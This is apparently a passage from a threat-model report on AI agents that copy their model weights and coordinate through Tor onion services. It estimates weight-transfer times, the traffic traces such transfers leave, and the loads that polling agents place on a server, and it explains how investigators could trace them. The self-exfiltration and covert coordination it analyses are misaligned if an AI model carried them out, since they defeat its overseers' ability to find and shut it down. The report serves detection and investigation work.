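The agent's use of an AI model also leaves evidence. If the agent uses a model through an AI company's online service, the company can close the agent's account and may keep records of its requests. If the agent runs the model itself, it needs a machine with enough fast memory. A 1 TB model, for example, would not fit in the 640 GB of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Investigators may therefore learn more from companies that rent out such machines than from companies that host ordinary websites, though they would still have to distinguish the agent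 from legitimate customers.

A careful agent would probably be harder than a human operator to find through its web pages and log-ins, but no harder to find through an internet provider's records. How much this helps the agent depends on whether investigators can get those records and know its onion address.

### Moving a model's weights through Tor

An agent that copies itself with its model has to transfer the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The transfer time is:

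`time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter / speed`

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 TB. A model a tenth that size takes up 100 GB. The speeds in the table are assumptions, because the speed of a Tor connection varies with its relays and other people's traffic.

| Assumed average speed | 100 GB | 1 TB |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 MB a second | 2.3 days | 23.1 days |
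| 1 MB a second | 27.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 5 MB a second | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 MB a second | 2.8 hours | 27.8 hours |

Using several circuits at once could shorten the transfer of a large model, but the circuits would normally share a guard and would always share the server's internet connection. An interrupted transfer would take longer unless the program could resume it. Tor therefore slows the copying but does not prevent it.

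The transfer would also be easy to notice. At 1 MB a second and about 1,400 bytes per packet, the server would send roughly 43,000 packets a minute. A router that samples one packet in 1,000 would record about 43 a minute for more than 11 days. Those records would show that the machine used Tor heavily, but they wouldn't reveal its onion address. An investigator who already had the address could send requests to it to test whether it belonged to that machine.

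Sending the same 1 TB directly, without Tor, would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. A provider's records could then link the sender's and receiver's IP addresses, and an investigator who had found one copy could use that link to look for the other.

### Many agents polling one address

Agents that exchange only short messages would need little bandwidth, but they could still overload an onion service by connecting too often. According to Hopper, a Tor client can reuse its connection if it makes another request within ten minutes. An agent that checks for messages every minute may need only one introduction request, while an agent that checks every 15 minutes may need a new one each time.

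The table assumes that the agents spread their connections evenly and need a new introduction request for each check.

| Number of agents | Every 15 minutes | Every hour | Every day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 11 a second | 3 a second | 0.1 a second |
| 100,000 | 111 a second | 28 a second | 1.2 a second |
| 1,000,000 | 1,111 a second | 278 a second | 12 a second |
| 5,000,000 | 5,556 a second | 1,389 a second | 58 a second |

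A million agents checking in every hour would exceed the default limit of 250 requests a second. Five million, roughly the size of Mevade's Tor botnet, would send more than five times as many requests as the service could answer. A weak server would fail with fewer agents. About 83,000 agents checking in every hour would produce 23 requests a second, the average rate that overloaded Lee and colleagues' test service.

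The agents could divide themselves among several onion addresses. This would reduce the load on each server but also create more servers to find and more hosting accounts to trace.

Heavy polling may also help investigators locate the server. If the service has turned on client puzzles, polling by its own agents could raise the puzzle difficulty it publishes. Lee and colleagues used this published difficulty to locate servers, but only during deliberate floods, so nobody has shown that the method would work with ordinary polling.

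Shutting down a botnet's control server might not stop the load on Tor. During the Mevade overload, the Tor Project warned that removing the server might not help, because the bots' attempts to reach it were causing the damage. Hopper added that Tor clients handled failed descriptor lookups badly, so blocking the address could make them build more circuits. After Microsoft's clean-up had reduced the immediate threat, he warned that the remaining infected machines could still revive the botnet.
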